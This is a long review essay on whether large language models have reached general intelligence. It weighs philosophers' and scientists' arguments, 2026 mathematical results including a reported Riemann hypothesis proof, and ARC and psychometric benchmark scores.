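The four began with a common informal definition: a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They then required sufficient breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and sufficient depth, meaning strong performance in those domains. They set no exact threshold, because they think any would be arbitrary, and relied on clear cases instead. For example, a person has general intelligence, but a pocket calculator doesn't, even though it multiplies better than any person.

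Johnson, who wrote about their work for the university, lists four things that they think general intelligence does not require:

- perfection, since experts make mistakes even in their own fields;
- mastery of everything, since no person can do every cognitive task;
- a human way of thinking, since the brain is only one possible design;
- superintelligence, meaning ability beyond that of any human.

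They sorted the evidence into three levels:

| Level | What it takes | Their verdict on the best LLMs in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Reached |
| Expert | Gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Reached |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not needed, since few humans reach it |

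For the first level, they could cite a March 2025 study from their own university. In text conversations, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they picked the real person.

Chen and colleagues compared this with how we judge other people. We infer understanding from people's conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, because it is the best explanation of what they do. No single test is conclusive, but evidence accumulates.

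How fast evidence of general competence accumulates depends on whether the tests are independent. Suppose a system with general competence is twice as likely to succeed in any one domain as a system without it. Ten independent successes would multiply the odds of general competence by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. But if one rival explanation, such as test questions in the training data, could account for all ten, together they might multiply the odds by little more than two.

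### Their answers to the objections

Critics often call LLMs "stochastic parrots", meaning that they recombine patterns from their training text without understanding and so must fail on truly new problems. Chen and colleagues replied that current models do solve new problems. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. This result supports Chen and colleagues because the organisers write new questions every year.

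In their view, a system needs only to predict what would happen if circumstances were different to have a world model. A chatbot meets this standard if it can say what happens to a glass dropped on a stone floor and to the same glass dropped on a mattress. LeCun wants more, because a robot in a kitchen must predict the results of its own movements accurately enough to act on them.

The authors thought that even critics who say intelligence needs a body would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio. They added that the physicist Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They conceded that LLMs don't form independent goals and usually act only when a user starts a task, but argued that an oracle that gave accurate answers only when asked would still be intelligent. They also argued that even if LLMs need more data than children do, this doesn't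 make them less intelligent, because a chess master who took ten years to get good can play as well as one who took a year.

Several philosophers thought these answers were too quick. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Will Conner wrote that a generally intelligent system plausibly has to carry knowledge between domains, form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. The oracle example doesn't refute this, because it only works for readers who already agree that intelligence needs no goals. Conner also objected to the use of Hawking, who had a body and made his own decisions. Hawking fell ill at 21, after an ordinary childhood, so his case shows that a mind can keep working with very little movement, but not that it could develop without any. Conner also wrote that if general intelligence requires forming and pursuing goals, LLMs can't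 have it even in principle. That doesn't follow, because developers can connect an LLM to a program that gives it goals and keeps it running. Critics would have to show that no such addition could be enough.

Daniel Story noticed that the paper's definition of general intelligence shifts. The paper defines it by the tasks that humans can do, and some of those involve controlling a body. When critics bring up such tasks, the paper calls it anthropocentric to require them, although its own definition is anthropocentric too. Story is right. The paper could have said that "almost all" cognitive tasks leaves out the physical ones, but that would mean choosing a list of tasks, and another researcher could choose a different one.

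### Whether the word has changed its meaning

Marcus wrote a reply in *Nature* with Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist in Rome, and Valerio Capraro, who studies human behaviour in Milan. In the longer version, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accused the four of redefining AGI. They say that the term originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that high scores on benchmarks have taken its place. They cite a 2007 definition by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter:

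$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^{\pi}$$

Here π is the system, μ ranges over every environment a computer could simulate, and V is the system's expected reward in that environment. K is the length in binary digits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. An environment with a 10-digit description has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-digit description. A chess program earns high rewards in only a few environments, so its total is low. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find K for every environment.

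This definition supports the critics' point about breadth, because a handful of benchmarks is a tiny sample of all those environments. It doesn't support their other main claim, that the process behind an answer matters, because any two processes that earn the same rewards get the same V.

Economic definitions of AGI are older than Quattrociocchi and colleagues suggest. Mark Gubrud, a physicist who used the term in 1997, described systems that could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation.

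They are more convincing about robustness. They cite medical tests in which models still answered correctly after researchers removed key information, which suggests the models were not using it. Slight changes to the questions also made the same models unreliable. Tests using altered school problems and enlarged puzzles had raised a similar doubt in 2024 and 2025, and a 2025 definition of AGI by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues also requires dependable generalisation. The economic evidence is weaker. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, but this forecast depends as much on how quickly companies change as on what the machines can do.

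### The same verdict for different reasons

Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a 1964 experiment to show that similar behaviour can come from different processes. Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to distinguish photographs that contained people from those that didn't, and the pigeons then sorted photographs they had never seen. The pigeons' success doesn't show that they could reason flexibly about anything else.

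Their evidence about LLMs comes from an experiment that Quattrociocchi and others published in 2025. People and LLMs judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The models often reached the same verdict as the people but used different criteria. The difference was clearest for politically controversial sources with mixed or incomplete evidence. People often lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, citing a lack of corroboration or the consequences of being wrong. The models tended to give a confident verdict even when the material they received described the evidence as uncertain. The researchers call this "epistemia", meaning that plausible wording replaces the weighing of evidence.

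Brian Leiter, a philosopher of law, gave a similar example in the Leiter Reports discussion *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*. Law professors have found that LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges. He thinks this is because the models learn from written judgments, which leave out some of the reasons that influence judges.

This difference should worry anyone who relies on a chatbot's judgment. But the researchers found it in what the models wrote, including their confidence and reasons as well as their verdicts. The result therefore supports testing a wider range of behaviour, but it doesn't show that behaviour can't reveal how a system judges. Chen and colleagues never required perfection, so they could accept that LLMs do worse than people in this way and still call them generally intelligent.

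### Whether only the human mind is a black box

Alfredo Vannacci of the University of Florence attacked the comparison itself. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues as follows:

1. Chen and colleagues treat people and LLMs as two black boxes and judge both by their outputs.
2. Only the human mind is a black box. Nobody fully understands how it produces behaviour, and we get the concept of intelligence from it in the first place.
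3. We know how LLMs work, because engineers built them to predict tokens by statistical optimisation.
4. That mechanism is enough to explain what LLMs do, so we have no need to suppose that they understand anything.
5. To establish AGI, someone would need evidence that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour.

A complete account of a mechanism can't by itself rule out intelligence. Suppose neuroscientists could explain every sentence a person says by tracing electrical signals through neurons, without ever mentioning understanding. By the reasoning of step 4, we would then have no need to suppose that people understand anything, and no grounds for calling anyone intelligent, which is absurd.

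Vannacci could reply that people would still count as intelligent if a textbook explained how they think, because they are the original example of intelligence. But that reply relies on their place in the history of the concept, so it no longer matters whether anyone understands the mechanism. Being the original example also doesn't settle what else counts as intelligent. People got the idea of flight from birds and insects, and an engineer who understands every part of an aeroplane still says that it flies.

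Step 5 also requires something no working computer could provide, because a computer always does what its mechanism makes it do. Vannacci says AGI is not impossible in principle, but his test would exclude it.

Step 3 is the weakest. "Predicting tokens" describes GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely add, and the models that now prove theorems equally well, so it can't explain why the newer models succeed where GPT-2 failed. Bergen told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". In the clock arithmetic experiment, Nanda's team knew what they had trained the network to do, but they couldn't explain its answers until they found the angles inside it.

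### What we know about the machine

Vannacci is right that a system's origins matter when we interpret its behaviour. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, made this point better in the Daily Nous discussion. A glance is enough to recognise fruit in a grocery, unless you know that many people have been making convincing imitations. Developers train LLMs on human writing, so the models are likely to give human-sounding answers whether or not they understand anything. Those answers are therefore weaker evidence of understanding than the same answers from a person.

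Maudlin also imagined a table that lists a sensible reply to every possible conversation. It would pass the Turing test without being intelligent. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, conversations of 100 words would need 10³⁰⁰ entries, while the visible universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin granted that nobody could build such a table, but he only wanted to show that behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence. The example does show that, but Chen and colleagues were looking for the best explanation of what real chatbots do, and an impossible table can't be that explanation. Maudlin added that LLMs prove an unintelligent system can give mostly good outputs and be much smaller than the universe. This assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the question under dispute.

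The philosopher Edward Feser rejects the search for a best explanation. In Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, he writes that the definition is circular if "cognitive" tasks are tasks that need intelligence. He also finds it too broad, like a definition of gold as a yellow metal, which would include pyrite. For Feser, intelligence is the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. He says programs respond only to the physical form of words, so they can no more produce understanding than a stage magician's methods can produce real magic.

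Neurons also respond only to physical signals, so Feser needs a reason why brains are different. He holds that the human intellect is not material, but this means his argument won't persuade people who think it is. He also accepts that better programs will produce more convincing simulations, so no achievement by a machine could count against his view. Nor does his view give builders a reason to expect any particular failure.

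### The manuscripts of October

In February, Quattrociocchi and colleagues addressed a possible challenge to their view, that LLMs had solved some of the many problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They wrote that these proofs mainly showed rapid search and recombination of existing techniques, an assessment they attributed to the mathematician Terence Tao. They added that some Erdős problems had stayed open because they were obscure. At Leiter Reports, one reader quoted researchers who had used AI to solve a few of these problems and who admitted that the right expert could have solved them easily. Another reader saw no evidence that LLMs could produce original proofs, and no reason to expect any.

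On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems in mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release in *On mass-produced math*. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9 per cent. It fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27 per cent. Only 21 per cent of the results were counterexamples, which are often easier to find than general proofs. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen, a rate that Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

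People had little to do with most of the solutions. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of work by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each cost 100 to 1,000 dollars.

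The best-known manuscript concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the relevant zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, so the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most about x^(7/8). The full hypothesis would lower this bound to about x^(1/2). For x = 10¹⁶, the two bounds are about 10¹⁴ and 10⁸. This proof did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure and probably took far more computing than the others.

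Experts knew these problems and had tried to solve them. Häggström (2026), in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, mentions several questions about percolation, the study of how things spread through random networks, that he had worked on for years without success. Original proofs appeared within eight months, contrary to what the reader had expected.

The February remark about recombination is harder to judge. The zeta manuscript contains a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes, but its stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible. The mathematician Frank Calegari nevertheless called it a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH" (the Riemann hypothesis). So recombining known methods can produce results that experts could not reach.

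The next day, Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about the model's design, training, procedure or failure rate. He concluded that the system might be a legitimate step toward AGI, or might have no generality beyond mathematics and be a clever use of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. He was right about the design and training. But the announcement promised figures on attempted problems, and those figures imply a failure rate of about 91 per cent. OpenAI published prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten results, so outsiders could learn little about how the model had reached the rest.

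Others objected that the results had no practical use. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, acknowledged that he knew of no direct applications, but he expected some to follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas, as has often happened before.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof filled 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step the next day with several checking programs.

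Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length a letter in which Alpöge described who had done what. Alpöge had set out to combine two very different ideas, one of them new, that worked in a simplified problem. He steered Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem, and he wrote that from there Claude repeatedly left him in awe.

He gave one example. In the 1960s Sergei Stepanov found a way to prove a related hypothesis about functions, using the fact that a function can be zero several times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this property, so the new proof uses a chain of operations called theta lifts as a substitute. Claude suggested that the chain should have √X links for a sum of length X, so a sum of a million terms would need a thousand links. Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16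 November, just under six weeks.

Whether this reaches the third level depends on what "revolutionary" means. In March, Tao had said that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge's account describes a connection of this kind. If making such a connection counts as a breakthrough when people do it, critics can't dismiss it as mere recombination when a machine contributes. But part of the credit belongs to Alpöge, and a revolution also requires mathematicians to take up the ideas. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects them to need years to reconstruct the argument themselves.

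Chen and colleagues never required this level, so their case doesn't depend on the answer. The proof helps them mainly against the parrot objection, because no one had written a proof for the model to copy from its training text. It doesn't add evidence of breadth, since they had already counted mathematics among the domains where LLMs do well.

Hardly anyone expected the proof so soon. A week earlier, the typical forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 2035, and Tao had speculated about 2050. The critics' surprise therefore should not count against them more than anyone else's.

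### What Marcus says now

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" two days after the announcement, but denied that AGI had arrived. If it had, he argued, Claude would not have needed a mathematician to guide it. This standard is too high, because people need help too. Andrew Wiles repaired his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994 with Richard Taylor's help, and that doesn't count against his intelligence. Marcus also claimed, more carefully, that current AI could not have proved the hypothesis alone, and he may be right. The October results show that a model can solve hard open problems without a guide, but not that it could have solved this one.

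Marcus also called the proof inelegant, at 250,000 pages, and had heard of no new techniques in it. In his letter, Alpöge predicted that the proof would soon become much simpler. He also described new ideas in it, though other mathematicians will need time to judge how new they are.

His best argument is about checking. Lean tells a system at once whether a proof is valid, and mathlib, a library of more than two million lines that hundreds of people built over several years, gives it a store of proved results to use. Suppose that a model finds a correct proof with probability p on each independent attempt. With a reliable checker and N attempts, it gets a correct proof with probability

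$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 300 attempts give it a 95 per cent chance of solving it at least once. Without a checker, there would be no way to tell the good answers from the bad. Lean checks mathematical proofs, but it has no equivalent for business plans or medical treatments. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that such methods would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far he looks right.

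The argument has limits. Only 42 per cent of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, so the model seems to write many correct proofs that no checker has approved, although checkers may have helped to train it. Marcus also compared the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's victory, which he saw as a special-purpose use of brute force that led to little else. But Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and translates.

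Yudkowsky drew a much more alarming conclusion from similar premises. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that the methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including building better AI. He also said that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerous AI more often than any other problem, which made it harder to dismiss the proof by saying that the problem happened to suit machines. He and Marcus agree that checkable answers matter a great deal, but Yudkowsky thinks they will let AI advance far beyond mathematics. Williams leaves open a third possibility, that AI will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

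### Disagreements about facts and about a word

In 2011 Chalmers proposed a way to tell whether a dispute is only about a word: forbid the word and see what the parties still disagree about. Without the term "general intelligence", much of the February exchange disappears. Chen and colleagues and their critics in *Nature* all accept that LLMs do very well on many tests, make errors that people would not, and don't set their own goals. They mainly disagree about whether such a system deserves the name. Other disagreements survive the ban:

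| Disagreement | Does it survive without the term? | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Must a generally intelligent system have a body or goals of its own? | No | Each side states its definition |
| Can LLMs solve problems that are not in their training data? | Yes | The mathematics of 2026 has settled this in their favour |
| Could Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis alone? | Yes | Trials on comparable open problems, with and without a mathematician |
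| Do LLMs weigh uncertain evidence as carefully as people? | Yes | The news-source experiment, repeated with current models |
| Does skill at checkable tasks carry over to other work? | Yes | Long projects in which experts judge the results without knowing who did the work |
| Does a machine that behaves intelligently really understand? | Yes, for Feser | No test of behaviour |

Whether skill in one kind of work carries over to others matters most for the objection. Marcus and Yudkowsky expect different answers, and each could predict now which kinds of work AI will or won't be able to do by a given date. Corporate tax returns would make a good test case. Marcus quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone work one out. Software can verify a return's sums, but only an expert can say whether the company chose the right rules.

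## ARC and other tests of general ability

François Chollet, a software engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that AI researchers were testing the wrong thing. They compared machines with people at particular tasks, such as board games, that the machines' builders knew about in advance. Chollet proposed a way to measure whether a machine's skill carries over to unfamiliar work.

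In Chollet's version of the objection, F is the ability to learn new skills efficiently. He defines intelligence as this ability, so the premise that intelligence requires F is necessarily true. The remaining claim, that a given machine lacks F, can be tested.

### Skill that a builder can buy

A person who plays chess well is probably good at learning other things too, because nobody is born knowing chess. The same inference doesn't work for a machine, because its builder can write in the knowledge by hand or supply unlimited practice. Chollet says either method lets the builder "buy" skill.

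A program could play a video game by storing a good move for every situation it has seen and, in a new situation, using the move from the most similar old one. With enough recorded play it could master any video game, but it would be useless at anything else. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

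AI researchers have long complained that whenever a machine does something clever, critics say it isn't real thinking. Chollet replied that the critics had a point, because the intelligence behind a chess program belongs to the people who wrote it. This is a good answer for Deep Blue but a less convincing one for a system that learns for itself, which he granted may be intelligent.

He defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". In simplified form, each task contributes

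$$w\cdot\frac{G}{P+E}$$

and the system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks. Here w is the value we place on the task, G is how far the test situations go beyond those in practice, P is how much the system already knew that helps, and E is how much it learned from practice. Suppose that two systems become equally good at a task with w = 1 and G = 0.6, and that P is 0.1 for both. If E is 0.2 for one and 5.9 for the other, their results are 2 and 0.1, so the first counts as 20 times as intelligent on this task.

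Chollet measures these quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter did, so nobody can calculate them exactly. He didn't claim to have found the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, raises doubts about whether everything we call intelligence is efficient learning, but still treats efficient learning as a sign of intelligence.

### The puzzles

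Chollet's practical test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. You have to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every square right.

In one puzzle, the first grid contains part of a diagonal line and a red obstacle. In the second grid, the line continues until it reaches the obstacle and then bounces off, like a ball off a wall. Most people see the rule quickly. Practising this puzzle would not help with the others, because each has its own rule.

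ARC had 1,000 puzzles, and Chollet kept 200 of them secret. The puzzles contain no words and no pictures of real things. They assume only knowledge that he thinks people are born with or acquire very early: that objects hold together and persist, that agents have goals, and basic counting and geometry.

Chollet wrote that no existing machine-learning technique seemed able to approach ARC. He expected a machine that solved it as well as people do to be capable of a wide range of human tasks, though he called this highly speculative. As evidence, he pointed out that people's scores on similar IQ tests predict their success at other mental work. But he had rejected the same inference for chess, and a machine might be good at puzzles without having the other abilities that go with that skill in people.

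### From 2019 to December 2026

| Version | Launch | Early machine scores | Later machine scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1: grids | November 2019 | 20% (2020) | 55.5% (2024 competition); 87.5% (OpenAI's o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2: harder grids | March 2025 | Below 10% | 24% (2025 competition); 91.25% (2026 competition) |
| ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions | March 2026 | 0.26% | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026); 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

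The best competition score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33 to 55.5 per cent during 2024, according to ARC Prize (2024), a foundation that Chollet started with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent when it used 172 times as much computing power. Researchers at New York University had found that the average person solved about 64 per cent of a public set of the puzzles.

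Chollet called o3 an important advance in adapting to new tasks, but said it wasn't AGI because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He wrote that we would know AGI had arrived when nobody could devise tasks that were easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

Chollet's 2019 doubts held up well for LLMs that answer without first working through the problem, which still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026. Reasoning models, which are the same kind of network with further training, succeeded. Chollet had allowed for this by saying that methods derived from neural networks might one day generalise better.

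**ARC-AGI-2.** The second version kept the coloured grids but made trying huge numbers of possible rules a less effective way to solve the puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between 2 and 10 people attempted each puzzle and that, together, people without training could solve all of them. The average participant scored about 60 per cent. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent, at 20 cents a puzzle. According to IntuitionLabs, the company Poetiq reached 54 per cent that December with a system that repeatedly refined its answers.

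Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that on 4 December 2026 the foundation announced that Yi-Chia Chen had won with a score of 91.25 per cent. Four teams passed the target of 85 per cent. All the winning systems can run without an internet connection, so they don't depend on the largest commercial models.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard. Several copies of an LLM write and test programs that might carry out the rule, and another process inspects and revises their answers. Frieder attributes the result to many design choices rather than any single component.

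**ARC-AGI-3.** The third version consists of games that come with no rules or stated goals, so a player has to find out what winning means. At its launch, ARC Prize (2026) gave the scores as 100 per cent for humans and 0.26 per cent for the best AI. These figures are easy to misread, because the score depends on efficiency. For each level that a system completes, it gets roughly

$$\min\left(1,\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

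where a is the number of actions it took and h is the number that a good human player needed. A system that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores only 1 per cent for that level, although it has won. The human figure means that people can complete every game, not that a typical person would score 100 per cent.

Later models did little better at first. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1 per cent. Part of the problem was the software around the models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that in July the company tripled GPT-5.6's scores by letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories.

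In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. With software that preserved its reasoning, it scored 99.9 per cent. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the whole test cost about 19,000 dollars with the second setup, compared with 26,000 with the first. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. This is strong evidence, at least for small games, against the claim that such systems can't learn something new as efficiently as people.

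Models still score lower with the standard software than with software that preserves their reasoning between moves. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent with the standard software and 100 per cent with the other, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8 and 97.5 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard software, at 81.2 per cent. The standard software makes it easier to compare companies' models, but the software that preserves reasoning is fairer for comparing machines with people, because people don't lose their train of thought between moves.

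### A better test or a higher standard

According to The Decoder, Chollet has said that a true AGI would eventually solve ARC-AGI-3, because ordinary people can. He treats success as necessary for AGI but not sufficient. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and says its tests measure the remaining gap between current AI and that standard.

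By that definition, ARC-AGI-2 was a correction, because it tested the same ability in the same format and made a shortcut harder to use. ARC-AGI-3 also requires players to explore and choose goals, but untrained people do these things too. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will be about creating new ideas. The foundation will have raised the standard if only unusually inventive people can pass it, but not if ordinary people can pass without training.

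One weakness of Chollet's 2024 criterion is that two very different minds will probably always find different things easy, so a determined tester may keep finding tasks that suit people better than machines. The same method would count against people if testers chose tasks that suit machines. Most LLMs, for example, can summarise a page in any of twenty languages, but a person who can't may still be generally intelligent.

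How long each gap lasts is better evidence than whether someone can find another gap. Machines took five years to score above 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and less than six months to do so on ARC-AGI-3. But more people were trying by then, with 1,430 teams in the 2024 competition and 8,466 in the 2026 competition.

ARC also leaves out half of Chollet's definition, because its scores don't account for priors (P) or experience (E). Nobody knows how much of what an LLM has learned from the Internet helps it with the puzzles. In 2019 Chollet wrote that researchers should not use such a test on systems that start with more knowledge than the test assumes, and LLMs plainly start with more. Cost is a poor substitute for experience because it measures computing. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems of similar accuracy differed in cost efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

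*PotARCin* (2026) proposes using the original puzzles, rather than harder ones, to check whether a model that has found a rule can use it in closely related tasks. For example, a model that has understood how the line bounces should also be able to recognise a grid in which the line bounces wrongly.

### Tests built on theories of human ability

A different approach is to start from a psychological theory of what human intelligence consists of and test each part. In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues did this in *A Definition of AGI*. They defined AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their ten categories come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up from a century of data on which test scores go together. Each category is worth 10 points:

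| Category | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The scores for individual abilities are more useful than the total. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories because its connection strengths didn't change as people used it, so it couldn't learn a job over several months as a new employee does.

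Adding up the points assumes that strength in one category can make up for weakness in another, which is what a critic's necessity premise denies. Someone who thinks that all ten are necessary could multiply the scores instead and take the tenth root:

$$\left(a_1\times a_2\times\dots\times a_{10}\right)^{1/10}$$

GPT-5 would then score zero. Human psychology doesn't tell us which formula is right, because healthy people have all ten abilities to some degree.

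In March 2026 Google DeepMind published its own framework in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues. According to the paper, earlier efforts, including those of Chollet and Hendrycks, didn't cover the whole of human cognition or compare machines with people reliably. The framework lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions, such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

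The procedure has three stages:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be secret and varied, and outsiders should check them.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms.

The result is a profile of ten percentages instead of a single score. The paper shows only imaginary profiles, because good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are scarce.

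Burnell and colleagues predict that a system with a serious weakness in any faculty will probably be unable to do some real tasks that most people can do. This is a necessity premise that researchers can test. If a system did badly on the attention tests but could do every task that most people can, attention in the human sense would not be necessary. They accept that some features of human thought may not matter in machines, and they score what a system does regardless of how it does it.

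Burnell and colleagues give an example profile of a system that beats the median person in all ten faculties. Few people could do this. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, would be above the median in all of them. In fact, people who do well in one faculty tend to do well in the others. If scores follow the usual bell curve and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, the figure is one in eleven. A critic who required this of a machine would then be setting a standard that about nine in ten people would fail. Burnell and colleagues don't make it a condition of AGI. They say such a system would probably do well in many real situations.

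### Whether machines have one general ability

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is the original reason for speaking of "general intelligence". A single factor usually accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the differences between people's scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for a similar factor in LLMs, treating each model as a person taking the tests.

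On four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, one factor explained 92 per cent of the differences between models released from March 2023 to March 2024. For models released after September 2024, when reasoning models appeared, it explained 64 per cent. Krakauer takes this as evidence that models were becoming more specialised.

That may be so, but the groups contained only eight and four models. With four models, three factors are always enough to explain all the variation in the scores, so the largest must explain at least a third of it even if the scores are random. Krakauer says that there are too few data for firm conclusions. The 92 per cent figure is doubtful too, because newer models tend to be better at everything, which makes scores on different tests correlate whether or not the models have a general ability.

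*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that researchers should stop trying to measure intelligence in machines, since the word covers a loose family of abilities, and should instead measure how widely and reliably a system performs. An average score isn't enough. On a test with equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, a system that does all the easy tasks and half the hard ones has the same average as one that does three-quarters of each, but the second is harder to rely on because it fails at some easy tasks.

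They also found that people did not consistently prefer models with higher ARC scores in a public comparison of chatbots. This supports their doubt about ARC, though people may prefer an answer because it is friendly or well laid out. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Measuring breadth runs into the problem Majumdar raised, because someone has to choose the tasks.

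### How general people are

Critics often contrast the patchy skills of machines with a flexible human mind. David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argued in 2025 that intelligence means doing "more with less" by applying a few deep ideas to many problems. Physicists, for example, use the same inverse square law for gravity and electric charge. By that definition, a vast collection of separate skills would not count as intelligence. Kilov replies in *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) that human expertise is mostly such a collection.

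Kilov's best-known evidence is a 1980 experiment by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak. Participants had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Before trying the problem, participants read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. When the researchers presented the story as part of a memory test, only 3 of 15 people found the solution. In other versions, when the researchers told people to use the story, 76 to 100 per cent found at least part of the solution.

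Experts have similar trouble. Radiologists, who search images for a living, are no better than other people at finding Wally in a crowded picture. Chess masters lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random. Skilled bridge players adapt to changed rules less easily than beginners do. Kilov concludes that if we call people intelligent despite this, we should be willing to call a machine made of millions of specialised parts intelligent too.

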